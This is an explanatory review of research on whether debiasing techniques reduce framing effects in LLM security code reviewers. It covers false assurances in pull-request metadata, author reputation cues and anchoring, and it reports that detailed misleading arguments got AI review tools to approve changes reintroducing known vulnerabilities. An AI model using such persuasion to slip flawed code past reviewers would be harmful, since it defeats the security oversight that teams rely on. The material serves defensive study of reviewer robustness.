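# Do human debiasing techniques work on LLM security reviewers? Considering the opposite, explicit warnings and framed metadata

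## LLM security reviewers, framed metadata and the idea of debiasing

An LLM security reviewer is a large language model (LLM) that reads code, or a proposed change to code, and reports whether it contains a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example, to steal data or get past a login. Software teams run these reviewers on changes before accepting them. The reviewer usually also reads what the contributor wrote about the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) that this text can change the verdict even when the code stays the same.

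People's judgements are similarly swayed by the wording of a problem, a number they happened to see first, or the reputation of the speaker. Psychologists have spent decades testing remedies, and two of the best known are asking people to consider the opposite of what they believe and warning them about the bias in advance. Do these remedies also help a language model that reviews code? The question needs careful wording because the influences on a code reviewer differ somewhat from those in the classic experiments.

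### What a reviewer reads and returns

Many teams change their software through pull requests, which are proposed changes that contributors submit for review before anyone merges them into the project. The main part of a pull request is the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, by default with three unchanged lines on either side. A pull request also has metadata: a title, a description (or "body"), a message for each commit (a saved step of the change), the author's name, the branch name, and the results of any automated checks. The contributor writes most of the metadata.

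Human reviewers use metadata to understand a code change. In *LAURA*, a system for generating review comments, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer who learns the goal of a change from the title and body, gets a more specific idea of its purpose from the commit message and file path, and only then looks at the surrounding code. They reasoned that a model would benefit from the same information, which earlier research systems had mostly left out.

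Commercial review tools routinely give the model pull request metadata. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot products, Copilot code review combines the code changes with other context, such as the pull request's title and body, in a single prompt. Qodo's *Local and global metadata injection with multi-stage analysis* describes how Qodo Merge collects the title, branch name, original description, commit messages, diff and full text of every modified file. Qodo Merge then generates its own description and file summaries, which it can feed into the later review. A contributor's account of the change may therefore reach the review step twice, once directly and once through a summary by a model that had already read it. CodeRabbit also takes in titles, descriptions and commit messages, and has built-in checks on the quality of the title and the completeness of the description.

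In experiments the reviewer usually returns one of two verdicts, safe or vulnerable, but products return more. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes a reviewer that looks for familiar classes of flaw, such as SQL injection (user input that the database runs as a command) and faulty authentication, and can run on every pull request when it opens. The company's more general tool posts findings on particular lines, with a severity level and the reasoning behind each. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, it neither approves nor blocks a change. Each Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, and under a setting that GitHub offers as a preview, Copilot's approval can satisfy a project's approval rule just as a colleague's would. The harm from a swayed verdict depends a good deal on whether the tool can approve a change or only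 comments and leaves the decision to a person.

The tools' makers say they include metadata because the code shows what changed but often not why. CodeRabbit's *Context engineering* (2025) explains that the tool reads the titles and descriptions of past pull requests to learn why changes were made. CodeRabbit's *Knowledge Base overview* adds that it reads linked issues (the bug reports and requests that prompted the work) to check that a change does what someone asked for. Security can also depend on intent. Removing a login check from a web page creates a serious vulnerability if the page contains medical records, but is intended if the team has decided to make the page public, and the diff may look the same in both cases.

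Some indirect evidence suggests that context improves reviews. With the full LAURA system, GPT-4o wrote comments that were correct or at least helpful in 42.2% of cases, a relative gain of 37.3% over the same model alone, and Zhang and colleagues report that each of the system's three components contributed. But the context component combines titles, descriptions and commit messages with more of the surrounding code, so the result doesn't show how much the contributor's words helped. The study also rated review comments in general and did not measure how many vulnerabilities the reviewer caught.

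### The framing effect and its neighbours

The best-known demonstration that presentation can change a judgement is Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose the first programme, and 28% chose the second.

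Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure programme, and 78% chose the gamble.

Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, and both gambles leave 1/3 × 600 = 200 survivors on average. Tversky and Kahneman called the two problems "effectively identical", yet support for the sure option differed by 50 percentage points. They argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to play safe with gains and take risks to avoid losses. Describing the outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, while describing them as deaths sets it at zero. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so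 education and professional training don't guarantee protection against it.

Three related biases matter for code review. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value or verdict on a later judgement. In a classic experiment that Shahriar and colleagues recount, people who had seen the random number 65 estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations at 45%, while people who had seen 10 estimated it at 25%. The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of someone in one respect influence judgements about unrelated matters. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

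In a pull request, an earlier scan result can act as an anchor, a senior author's name can create a halo effect, and a description of the change as routine tidying could lead the reviewer to look for signs that it is routine. Shahriar and colleagues studied halo, anchoring and framing because these correspond to inputs a deployed reviewer receives. They used "framing" only for the wording of the task, such as whether the instruction refers to meeting standards or to finding threats. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also applies the word to metadata, treating the diff as the substance and the metadata as its presentation. In this wider sense, framing means presenting the same code with different surrounding text, and the framing effect is the resulting change in verdict.

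### Equivalent descriptions and false claims

The wider sense is convenient, but it hides a difference. In the disease problem, both groups received the same information. Anyone can convert one version into the other by subtraction, so a person who answers the two differently is being inconsistent, whatever the facts about the disease. A contributor who describes a change as safe adds a claim to the diff, and that claim may be false. A reviewer that becomes less suspicious after reading the claim is relying on it, which isn't inconsistent. Whether it is a mistake depends on how reliable such claims are and on what the code already shows.

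A little arithmetic gives a sense of the right weight. Suppose that one change in ten contains a vulnerability, and that contributors call the change safe in 90% of sound pull requests and 85% of vulnerable ones, since most people who introduce a flaw don't know they have done so. (The figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the odds of a vulnerability after reading the claim are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of those two rates:

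(1/9) × (0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.105

That is a probability of about 9.5%, down from 10%. The claim is very weak evidence, and a reviewer whose suspicion halved on reading it would be giving it far too much weight. If attackers make the claim more often than honest contributors do, the ratio rises above one and the claim should increase suspicion.

Some claims deserve even less weight because the reviewer can check them. If a contributor writes that a function tests the length of its input, and the function is in the diff, the reviewer can read the code, after which the claim should add nothing. Other claims concern things the reviewer can't see, such as whether a different service has already filtered the input. The metadata may then be the only evidence, and a careful reviewer would treat the claim as unverified and perhaps ask for proof. False claims can push the reviewer in either direction. A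 false assurance is an untrue statement that the code is safe or that a check exists, and a false alarm note is an untrue statement that a check is missing.

Metadata from AI coding agents is seldom badly wrong when nobody is attacking. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and classed the descriptions of 406 (1.7%) as poor matches for the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions sorted by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes that the agent had never made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions are generally close in meaning to the edits they accompany.

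So most metadata is roughly accurate, at least about what changed, but the 1.7% figure is uncertain. Gong and colleagues scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned were among those modified, and whether its language fitted the type of task. Against 600 hand-labelled cases, about a quarter of the mismatches this score flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed nearly half of the real ones. A description of the right length that names the right files would pass even if it wrongly called the code secure. The problem is becoming more pressing because GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots in August 2026, so one model now often reads another model's description of its own work.

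The aim is to stop metadata from overriding the code, and none of this supports a reviewer that treats metadata as worthless. The disease problem alone is a poor guide to the human evidence, because subtraction shows that its two versions are equivalent, whereas rewording a false assurance cannot show that it is false. Closer human parallels are studies of anchors, which influence people even when they know the anchors are arbitrary, studies of halo effects, and studies of misinformation, in which people keep relying on a false statement they have read, sometimes after learning that it was false.

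### Debiasing, and three questions about transfer

Debiasing is any step meant to reduce a bias's effect on a judgement. Five such steps are relevant here, and they differ in how much they leave to the reviewer.

A *fairness instruction* is a general request to be objective or unbiased that names no method. A *warning* states that a particular bias or misleading text may be present, but the reviewer still has to work out what to do about it. An *instruction to ignore* tells the reviewer to disregard named material, such as the description, that stays in view. *Considering the opposite* means asking what would be true, or what evidence would exist, if the reviewer's present view were wrong. A reviewer inclined to pass a change would suppose that it contains a vulnerability, and ask where the vulnerability would be and which lines would show it. *Redaction* requires nothing of the reviewer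 because someone removes the material before the review begins, but this removes honest explanations along with misleading ones.

To ask whether one of these techniques "transfers" from people to models is to ask at least three things.

One test of a debiasing technique is whether it restores the neutral baseline, meaning the verdicts the reviewer gives on the same code without the framing. Verdicts should be compared change by change, because a reviewer that flags 80 vulnerable changes at baseline and 80 after debiasing may have flagged a different 80. The baseline also contains errors. GitHub cautions that Copilot misses real problems and reports some that do not exist, and a technique that restores the baseline restores those errors too. The baseline is the right target when the metadata is false or empty, but a good reviewer ought to do better than that when the metadata is true and informative.

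Another question is whether the technique works without creating new errors. Answering it requires both the detection rate, which is the share of vulnerable code that the reviewer flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of sound code that it flags. In a hypothetical test with 100 vulnerable changes and 100 sound ones, a reviewer flags 80 of the vulnerable changes and 20 of the sound ones under neutral conditions. Reassuring descriptions reduce those numbers to 50 and 10, and adding a warning raises them to 80 and 45. The warning has lowered the reviewer's threshold, meaning how suspicious code must look before it is flagged, but has not made the reviewer better at telling vulnerable code from sound code. A test on vulnerable code alone would miss this, because the detection rate has fully recovered. This is a real risk because Shahriar and colleagues found that the biases mostly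 change how readily a model flags code, not its ability to detect vulnerabilities. A fair test needs metadata with false alarms as well as false assurances, since a remedy that only makes the reviewer flag more could do very well against false assurances and make errors from false alarms worse.

The last question is whether the technique works for the same reason in models as in people. Considering the opposite may help people by bringing to mind evidence they had passed over. A model given the same instruction might flag more code merely because the instruction hints that its writer expects a flaw. These effects are hard to tell apart on vulnerable code alone, but they can be distinguished by testing sound code too and checking whether the reviewer can point to the actual flaw. The second check matters because Shahriar and colleagues often saw models switch from "safe" to "vulnerable" without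 identifying the real vulnerability. Knowing why a technique works helps predict where it will fail. If a warning helps people mainly by making them try harder, its success with them is little evidence that it will help a model until someone shows that the model also examines the code more thoroughly after reading the warning.

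## How framing changes a security verdict

The simplest way to measure a framing effect is to show a model the same code several times and change only the words around it. Alexopoulos and colleagues did this with 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from real projects. They sampled the files from CrossVul, a collection that pairs files containing a publicly reported vulnerability with their fixed versions. The flaws were of four common kinds: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser), reading past the end of a block of memory, and writing past it. The median file had 707 lines, but the median fix changed only five, so a model often had to notice one missing check to tell a vulnerable file from its patched version.

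Six models each reviewed 497 files under five versions of the review prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. The neutral version gave no hint about security. Two versions suggested that the code had a vulnerability, one weakly and the other by asserting a specific type of flaw. The remaining two suggested that it had none, one weakly and one strongly.

### Declaring the code free of bugs

The strong assurance that the files were free of bugs lowered detection in all six models, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o-mini flagged 240 of the vulnerable files (97.2%) under the neutral prompt and 9 (3.6%) with the assurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, which was not statistically significant.

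The weak assurance lowered the two Claude 4.5 models' scores by less than two points each, but it lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 74.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 68.4% to 14.6%. Prompts that suggested a bug was present had little effect on most models, probably because five of the six already flagged at least 88% of the patched files under the neutral prompt, which left little room for an increase. The experiment is therefore a much better test of reassuring words than of alarming ones.

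Alexopoulos and colleagues put all of these statements in the review prompt, which the reviewer's operator writes, not in the pull request's metadata. A contributor can't normally edit that prompt, and a model has more reason to believe its operator than a stranger who wants a change merged. So the figures show how far words can move a verdict, but not how far a pull request description would.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked by hand whether each correct verdict came with a correct reason, and this changes the picture for the newer models. Under the neutral prompt, Sonnet 4.5 pointed to the real flaw in 42.4% of the vulnerable files it flagged. Under the strong assurance the share was 58.5%. Multiplying by the detection rates gives the share of all vulnerable files in which the model found the real flaw:

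neutral: 0.974 × 0.424 ≈ 41%

declared free of bugs: 0.755 × 0.585 ≈ 44%

For Opus 4.5 the same calculation gives about 52% and 55%. On balance, then, the lost detections were cases where the model had flagged a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. That makes the fall less alarming than it first looks, although a file flagged for the wrong reason may still get a person to look at it. This reassurance doesn't apply to GPT-4o-mini, which identified the real flaw in only 8 of the 247 files under the strong assurance.

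### Authors, tasks and earlier verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues tested cues closer to those a deployed reviewer would get. They gave eight models 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul dataset, along with 2,212 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. They kept the code identical and varied the stated author (a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, for example), the wording of the task, and the result of an earlier check.

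They measure susceptibility as the gap in detection rate between the alarming and reassuring versions of a cue, divided by the neutral detection rate. For example, a model that finds 80% of flaws under both neutral and alarming wording but 60% under reassuring wording has a susceptibility of 20/80, or 25%. The average across models was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring on an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These numbers compare two opposite cues, so they are usually larger than the gap between either cue and the neutral baseline. The framing average also combines the effects of task wording and of statements about the consequences of a mistake.

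In Mistral, DeepSeek and the two Llama models, naming a senior security engineer as the author lowered detection by 7 to 17 points from neutral, while naming a junior developer raised it by at most 7. Task wording had its larger effect in the opposite direction. Asking for violations of secure coding guidelines raised detection by about 16 points on average, while asking the model to verify that the code followed them lowered it by only 3.5.

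An earlier result affected detection more when it was stated as an explicit verdict. In five of the six models that responded in the expected direction, an explicit "safe" moved detection by an average of 11 points from neutral, compared with 4 points for a statement that the code had passed its pre-merge checks. The effect was even larger in a related experiment on code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) reports that two models stopped reporting nearly all smells when the prompt asserted that the code had already passed static analysis, in which software inspects code without running it.

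Framing shifted some models' verdicts in the opposite direction to the one expected. GPT 5.2 found more flaws when the code was attributed to a security expert, and an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" lowered its detection by 9 points. The author's reputation changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection by less than one point, because 12 vulnerable functions changed verdict in the expected direction and 15 in the other, which nearly cancelled out. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed on a second run with the same wording, since the model's answers vary a little. Even so, a small change in overall detection is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are stable.

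Susceptibility to framing also depended on the type of flaw. Shahriar and colleagues sorted the 14 most common classes into those a reader can recognise from a familiar pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice, and those that require reasoning about what the program will do, such as using memory after its release. Changing the author moved detection by 17.0 points for the reasoning classes and 8.6 for the others. The figures were 16.8 and 10.5 for earlier verdicts, and 23.2 and 18.0 for task wording. Statements about consequences affected both groups about equally. The researchers suggest that subtle flaws leave the model close to undecided, so a small change in framing is enough to change its answer. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the results. The pattern is a problem for security teams because simpler tools can often catch the obvious flaws, so teams need the model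 more for the subtle ones.

### Separating ability from threshold

Across 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, Shahriar and colleagues found that each one-point increase in detections came with a 0.994-point increase in false positives (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can describe this pattern.

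Suppose that a reviewer gives each piece of code a suspicion score and flags the code if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for sound and vulnerable code follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for vulnerable code centred on a higher score. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well the reviewer tells vulnerable code from sound code. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is negative when the reviewer leans towards flagging code and positive when it leans towards passing it.

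Both quantities follow from the detection rate, which this theory calls the hit rate, and the false positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With the midpoint at zero, the vulnerable curve is centred on d′/2 and the sound curve on −d′/2, which gives

z(hits) = d′/2 − c

z(false positives) = −d′/2 − c

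Subtracting the second line from the first, and then adding the two, gives

d′ = z(hits) − z(false positives)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false positives)]

In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hit rate of 0.974 (z ≈ 1.94) and a false positive rate of 0.957 (z ≈ 1.72) under the neutral prompt. Its sensitivity, d′, was therefore about 0.23 and its bias, c, about −1.83. The model could barely distinguish vulnerable files from the rest and flagged almost everything. When the model was told in the prompt that the code was free of bugs, the rates fell to 0.755 (z ≈ 0.69) and 0.549 (z ≈ 0.12), which gives a d′ of about 0.57 and a c of about −0.41.

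The threshold rose a long way. The model's ability to tell the files apart did not get worse, but it may not have improved either. If the files count as independent samples, the standard error of the rise in d′ is about 0.25, so the increase of 0.34 could easily be chance, while the change in c is more than ten times its standard error. The same calculation gives a similar pattern for all six models. Each cell shows the neutral prompt first and the strong assurance second.

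| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.06 → 0.25 | −1.88 → 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.00 → 0.25 | −0.48 → 1.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.19 → 0.12 | −1.76 → −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 0.23 → 0.40 | −1.58 → −0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.23 → 0.57 | −1.83 → −0.41 |
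| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.54 → 0.66 | −1.45 → −0.89 |

These d′ values are probably too low, because some of the "false positives" were correct. A patched file no longer has the reported flaw, but it may have others. When Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flags on patched files, 75% were true false positives and the rest pointed to real, unrelated bugs. For Opus 4.5, 57.5% of the flags pointed to real bugs. The sample covered only the neutral condition, so nobody can correct both halves of the table in the same way.

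Shahriar and colleagues' finding that detection and false-positive rates moved together also needs careful interpretation, because their models could hardly tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. On a balanced set of both, about half of all flags were wrong. When the two bell curves nearly coincide, moving the threshold changes both rates by almost the same amount. With a d′ of 0.2, raising c from 0 to 0.5 lowers detection by about 20 points and false positives by about 19. With a d′ of 2, the same shift lowers detection by 15 points and false positives by 9. A moving threshold would therefore produce a slope near one in weak reviewers, but a better reviewer's threshold could move just as far without changing the two rates equally.

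Thresholds differ between models for reasons other than framing. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models on C and C++ functions, first alone and then with notes from a static analysis program. Without the notes, DeepSeek's flash model found 45% of the vulnerable functions and flagged roughly 27% of the patched ones. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it found 78% and flagged 64%. Reasoning mostly made the model more likely to flag any function, since d′ works out at about 0.5 without reasoning and 0.4 with it. Liu and Gao also found that false assurances swayed verdicts more than false alarms did. A simple shift of threshold can't explain that, so the threshold account is incomplete.

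A shift in threshold can be justified, since metadata can be real evidence about the code. But Shahriar and colleagues argue that their models were not using context sensibly. They reason that an alarming cue should lead to closer inspection, which would find nothing in sound code, so false positives should not rise.

This argument is not quite sufficient, because if junior developers really do introduce more flaws, a sensible reviewer would be more suspicious of their code and would wrongly flag more of it. The models' explanations are better evidence. GPT 5.2 newly flagged nine vulnerable functions when told that a security expert had written them. It identified the actual flaw in two, and five of its explanations were plainly wrong. Nine cases are few, but a model that had used the cue to read more carefully should have done better.

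### What a remedy has to restore

A warning that only lowers the reviewer's threshold for flagging code adds false positives. Most of them fall on honest contributors, because the warning applies to every pull request and most pull requests contain nothing misleading.

A hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 detects 84% of vulnerable changes and flags 16% of sound ones. If false assurances raise its threshold by 0.5 on the vulnerable changes that carry them, detection of those changes falls to 69%. Adding a warning that lowers the threshold by 0.5 on every change brings detection of the misdescribed changes back to 84%. But the warning also lowers the threshold for sound changes with honest descriptions, which no false assurance had raised, so the reviewer now flags 31% of them instead of 16%.

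The false positives added by the warning appear only when the test also includes sound code with neutral or honest metadata and leaves the warning in place. To show that the remedy removed the framing effect, both the miss rate and the false-positive rate must return to baseline under those conditions. A test on vulnerable code alone would miss the added false positives. A test that attached the same false assurance to both vulnerable and sound code would also miss them, because the warning would cancel the assurance in both groups.

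Restoring a reviewer's neutral verdicts is sometimes hardly worthwhile. For Sonnet 4.5, it would raise the detection rate by 22 points and the false positive rate by 41, though some of the flags counted as false positives point to real bugs. The hand-checked explanations suggest that the model would probably give the wrong reason for most of the regained detections. A team that has to read every flag might prefer the framed reviewer. For such a reviewer, a remedy that improved d′ would be more useful than one that only restored the neutral verdicts.

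### Misleading text that had little effect

At least one study, however, found reviewers hard to sway. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, and added comments falsely claiming, for instance, that someone had already reviewed the code or that protection existed elsewhere. Thornton tested eight models in 9,366 evaluations, and none showed a statistically significant change in detection (all p > 0.21). Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws in uncommented code and 94% with the misleading comments, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%. More elaborate deceptions, which Thornton tried on 30 of the programs, worked no better than the simple ones.

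The result is fairly persuasive for the commercial models on this material. If misleading comments had lowered their detection rate by ten points, the test would almost certainly have shown it. The result is less informative about the open models. With the comments, Llama 3.3 missed 12 flaws it had found without them and found 11 it had missed, so its total barely moved even though nearly a quarter of its verdicts changed. Thornton ran each case only once, so there is no way to tell how many of these changes the comments caused. With that many reversals, the data are compatible with a true fall in detection of about ten points.

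Other features of the test probably made it easier for models to resist the comments. The programs were only about 15 to 60 lines long, each had a single flaw, and a static analysis tool could detect all of the flaws. Thornton didn't include code without flaws, so the false positive rate is unknown. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the response contained any of a set of keywords, so a model could get credit for repeating a term from the comment. An audit of 14 responses to the more elaborate comments found only one such case.

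The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement with Shahriar and colleagues, because both studies included Llama 3.3 and GPT 5.2. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests on Python code, Llama 3.3's detection rate differed by 20.5 points depending on whether it was told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable or safe. Only part of that gap is a fall from the neutral rate, because it compares two opposite cues, but it is still substantial. The more likely causes of the disagreement are the types of flaw tested and the position of the framing text. Thornton's short examples resemble the easily recognised flaws for which Shahriar and colleagues found framing had less effect, and a comment inside the code may carry less authority than a statement in the review request.

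Blunt claims can even backfire. After the prompt experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues tested two review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on changes that reintroduced 33 old vulnerabilities into copies of real projects. With plain metadata, the tools rejected 29 of the 33. Adding stock claims of authority or correctness in 264 tests got only one of those 29 approved, and the tool rejected that one in all five repeat reviews. In one case, Claude Code approved a change with plain metadata but rejected it when the description made a false claim, because the claim contradicted the code. In another, its review said that real security engineers would not need to state their credentials in a comment.

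Metadata can still do harm. After repeated revision, detailed arguments about the particular code won approval for all but one of the 29 rejected changes. Metadata seems to be persuasive when it gives the reviewer a plausible account of the code, which a bare claim of authority does not. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) sets up a broader comparison of this kind by keeping a vulnerable change fixed and varying only the framing in the pull request. This separates flaws that an agent can't see from flaws that it sees but is persuaded not to report.

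### Newer models

The most recent models in the two main experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have since had several successors. Liu and Gao provide some newer evidence from seven models made by four Chinese companies, including Alibaba's qwen3.7-flash, dated July 2026. They gave the models notes that falsely said a missing check was present. These notes lowered detection by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models, compared with true notes about the same operations. All seven ran with reasoning switched off and saw single functions without the rest of the program, so they may have been easier to mislead than a full review tool.

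*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides a useful neutral baseline for the Claude 5.5 models. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 patches to Django, a widely used web framework, of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, and they looked for functional faults, not security flaws. Over 810 reviews, they rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. Treating rejections as flags gives a d′ of about 1.15 and a c of about 0.8. The labels are open to some dispute because, for 32 of the wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the patch got wrong.

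These reviewers lean towards acceptance, whereas most of the models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested flagged nearly everything. That difference affects how many detections a reassuring description could prevent. Raising the threshold by 0.5 would lower a detection rate of 97% by about 5 points but a rate of 41% by about 18, because many more cases lie close to the threshold. The same words could therefore shift the threshold equally in a newer and an older model, yet reduce the newer model's detections more. Shen and colleagues plan a later study that varies a note from the patch's author, which would test this.

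## Considering the opposite in people

In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested the assumption that people who are told to be fair know how to be. They suspected that several biases share a cause that Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier, which is that people don't consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, getting people to consider those possibilities should reduce the biases, even if they try no harder to be fair.

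Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with about 150 people. In the first, students who supported or opposed capital punishment read about two studies of whether it deters murder, which reached opposite conclusions. People in this position tend to find the study they agree with more convincing and to look for faults in the other. The second experiment was about impressions of personality. Someone checking whether a stranger is an extravert tends to ask questions that an extravert would answer "yes" to, and so learns little that could show the stranger isn't one.

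Some participants received a fairness instruction to be as objective and unbiased as possible. Others were told to consider the opposite. When rating the death penalty studies, they were to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had produced the opposite result. The researchers also tested materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the fairness instruction did.

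This comparison is more informative than one with people who received no instruction, because both groups knew they were supposed to do better but only one was given a way to do it. The fairness instruction also made it more obvious what the researchers hoped to see, so if participants were only trying to please, it should have worked at least as well as the instruction to consider the opposite. The result suggests that people already meant to be fair but lacked a procedure for it.

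The death penalty instruction also didn't tell people which way to change their judgments. A supporter of capital punishment who followed it might have become more critical of one study and less critical of the other. In code review, the equivalent question would be, "Would I consider this input check adequate if the description had called the change risky?" That question doesn't presume a flaw, so it shouldn't simply lower the reviewer's threshold for flagging code. Many later experiments use the name "considering the opposite" for a more one-sided task, in which people list reasons why a particular view is wrong.

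### How a claim changes the evidence people use

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain why listing such reasons should help. Suppose someone is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. They test the possibility that it costs exactly that by searching their memory for facts that would fit, such as the price of a Mercedes or a BMW. Those facts then stay easy to recall. When the person has to give their own estimate, they rely on what comes to mind most easily, which is now mostly expensive cars, so the estimate is too high.

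On this account, the 40,000 figure can affect a person's estimate even if they only consider it and don't believe it. Deliberately searching for contrary evidence, such as the prices of small cars, makes that evidence easy to recall as well, so the estimate draws on a more balanced set of facts. This remedy has an advantage over simply adjusting the estimate, which requires people to guess how strongly the anchor has affected them.

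The same process may cause many other errors. In *Selective hypothesis testing*, Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) argue that people often test one possibility and neglect its rivals, and that this could explain findings from several separate fields. They add that testing only one possibility is often efficient, which may be true of code review too, since most changes do roughly what their descriptions say.

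In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before choosing between two possible answers to a general knowledge question, people wrote down every reason for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason. The researchers expected this to make people's confidence more accurate. Mussweiler and colleagues cite this work as showing that people become less sure of an answer when they list arguments against it. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), Wolfe and Britt found that similar guidelines, for considering evidence on both sides, cut the share of people showing "myside bias", a close relative of confirmation bias, from 50% to 27.5%.

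### Car experts and an owner's price

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the technique outside the laboratory. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. He told each expert that he thought the car should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked whether this was too high or too low. He told half of them that a friend considered 2,800 too low or 5,000 too high, and asked for arguments against his price. He then asked all of the experts what they thought the car was worth.

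| Average estimate, in marks | Owner suggested 2,800 | Owner suggested 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against the owner's price | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Although the experts could inspect the car, the owner's opinion moved their estimates by more than 1,000 marks. Asking them for reasons against that opinion reduced the effect by two thirds. The size of this reduction is very uncertain because each average comes from only 15 people. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 1,370 marks, so the technique may have done almost nothing or removed the whole effect. No group valued the car without hearing a price, so we can't tell whether the technique returned estimates to what they would have been without one.

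Another problem is that the experts who gave reasons had also heard a friend's opinion that contradicted the owner's, which alone could have moved their estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues considered a related explanation, that experts felt it would be rude to contradict a customer until he invited them to. They point out that politeness wouldn't stop experts from going above an owner's figure of 2,800 marks, yet the technique raised those experts' estimates too. This answers the politeness explanation well, but the friend's opinion could explain changes in both directions.

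They also found that experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates, as expected if the arguments were changing the estimates. But the correlation was modest (r = −0.39) and not significant at the usual threshold, and there was no reliable correlation for the low price.

In the second experiment, which involved no friend or customer, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. The students first compared each chance with either 20% or 80%, and were told that a random process had chosen these numbers. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and some listed none.

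When students listed no reasons, their estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. When they listed reasons against the anchor, their estimates were 0.38 standard deviations lower after the high anchor. When they listed reasons supporting it, their estimates were 1.56 standard deviations higher. These figures are rough because each group had about ten students, but the researchers found no sign that only opposing reasons affected estimates. Listing reasons seemed to move estimates in the direction of the reasons, whether they opposed or supported the anchor.

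This result complicates the idea of rebalancing. Listing contrary reasons adds a second influence without removing the first, and the two cancel only if they are equally strong. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the technique can distort an accurate judgement when someone corrects for an influence that wasn't there. Similarly, a code reviewer who always lists reasons why a change might be vulnerable could flag sound code more often.

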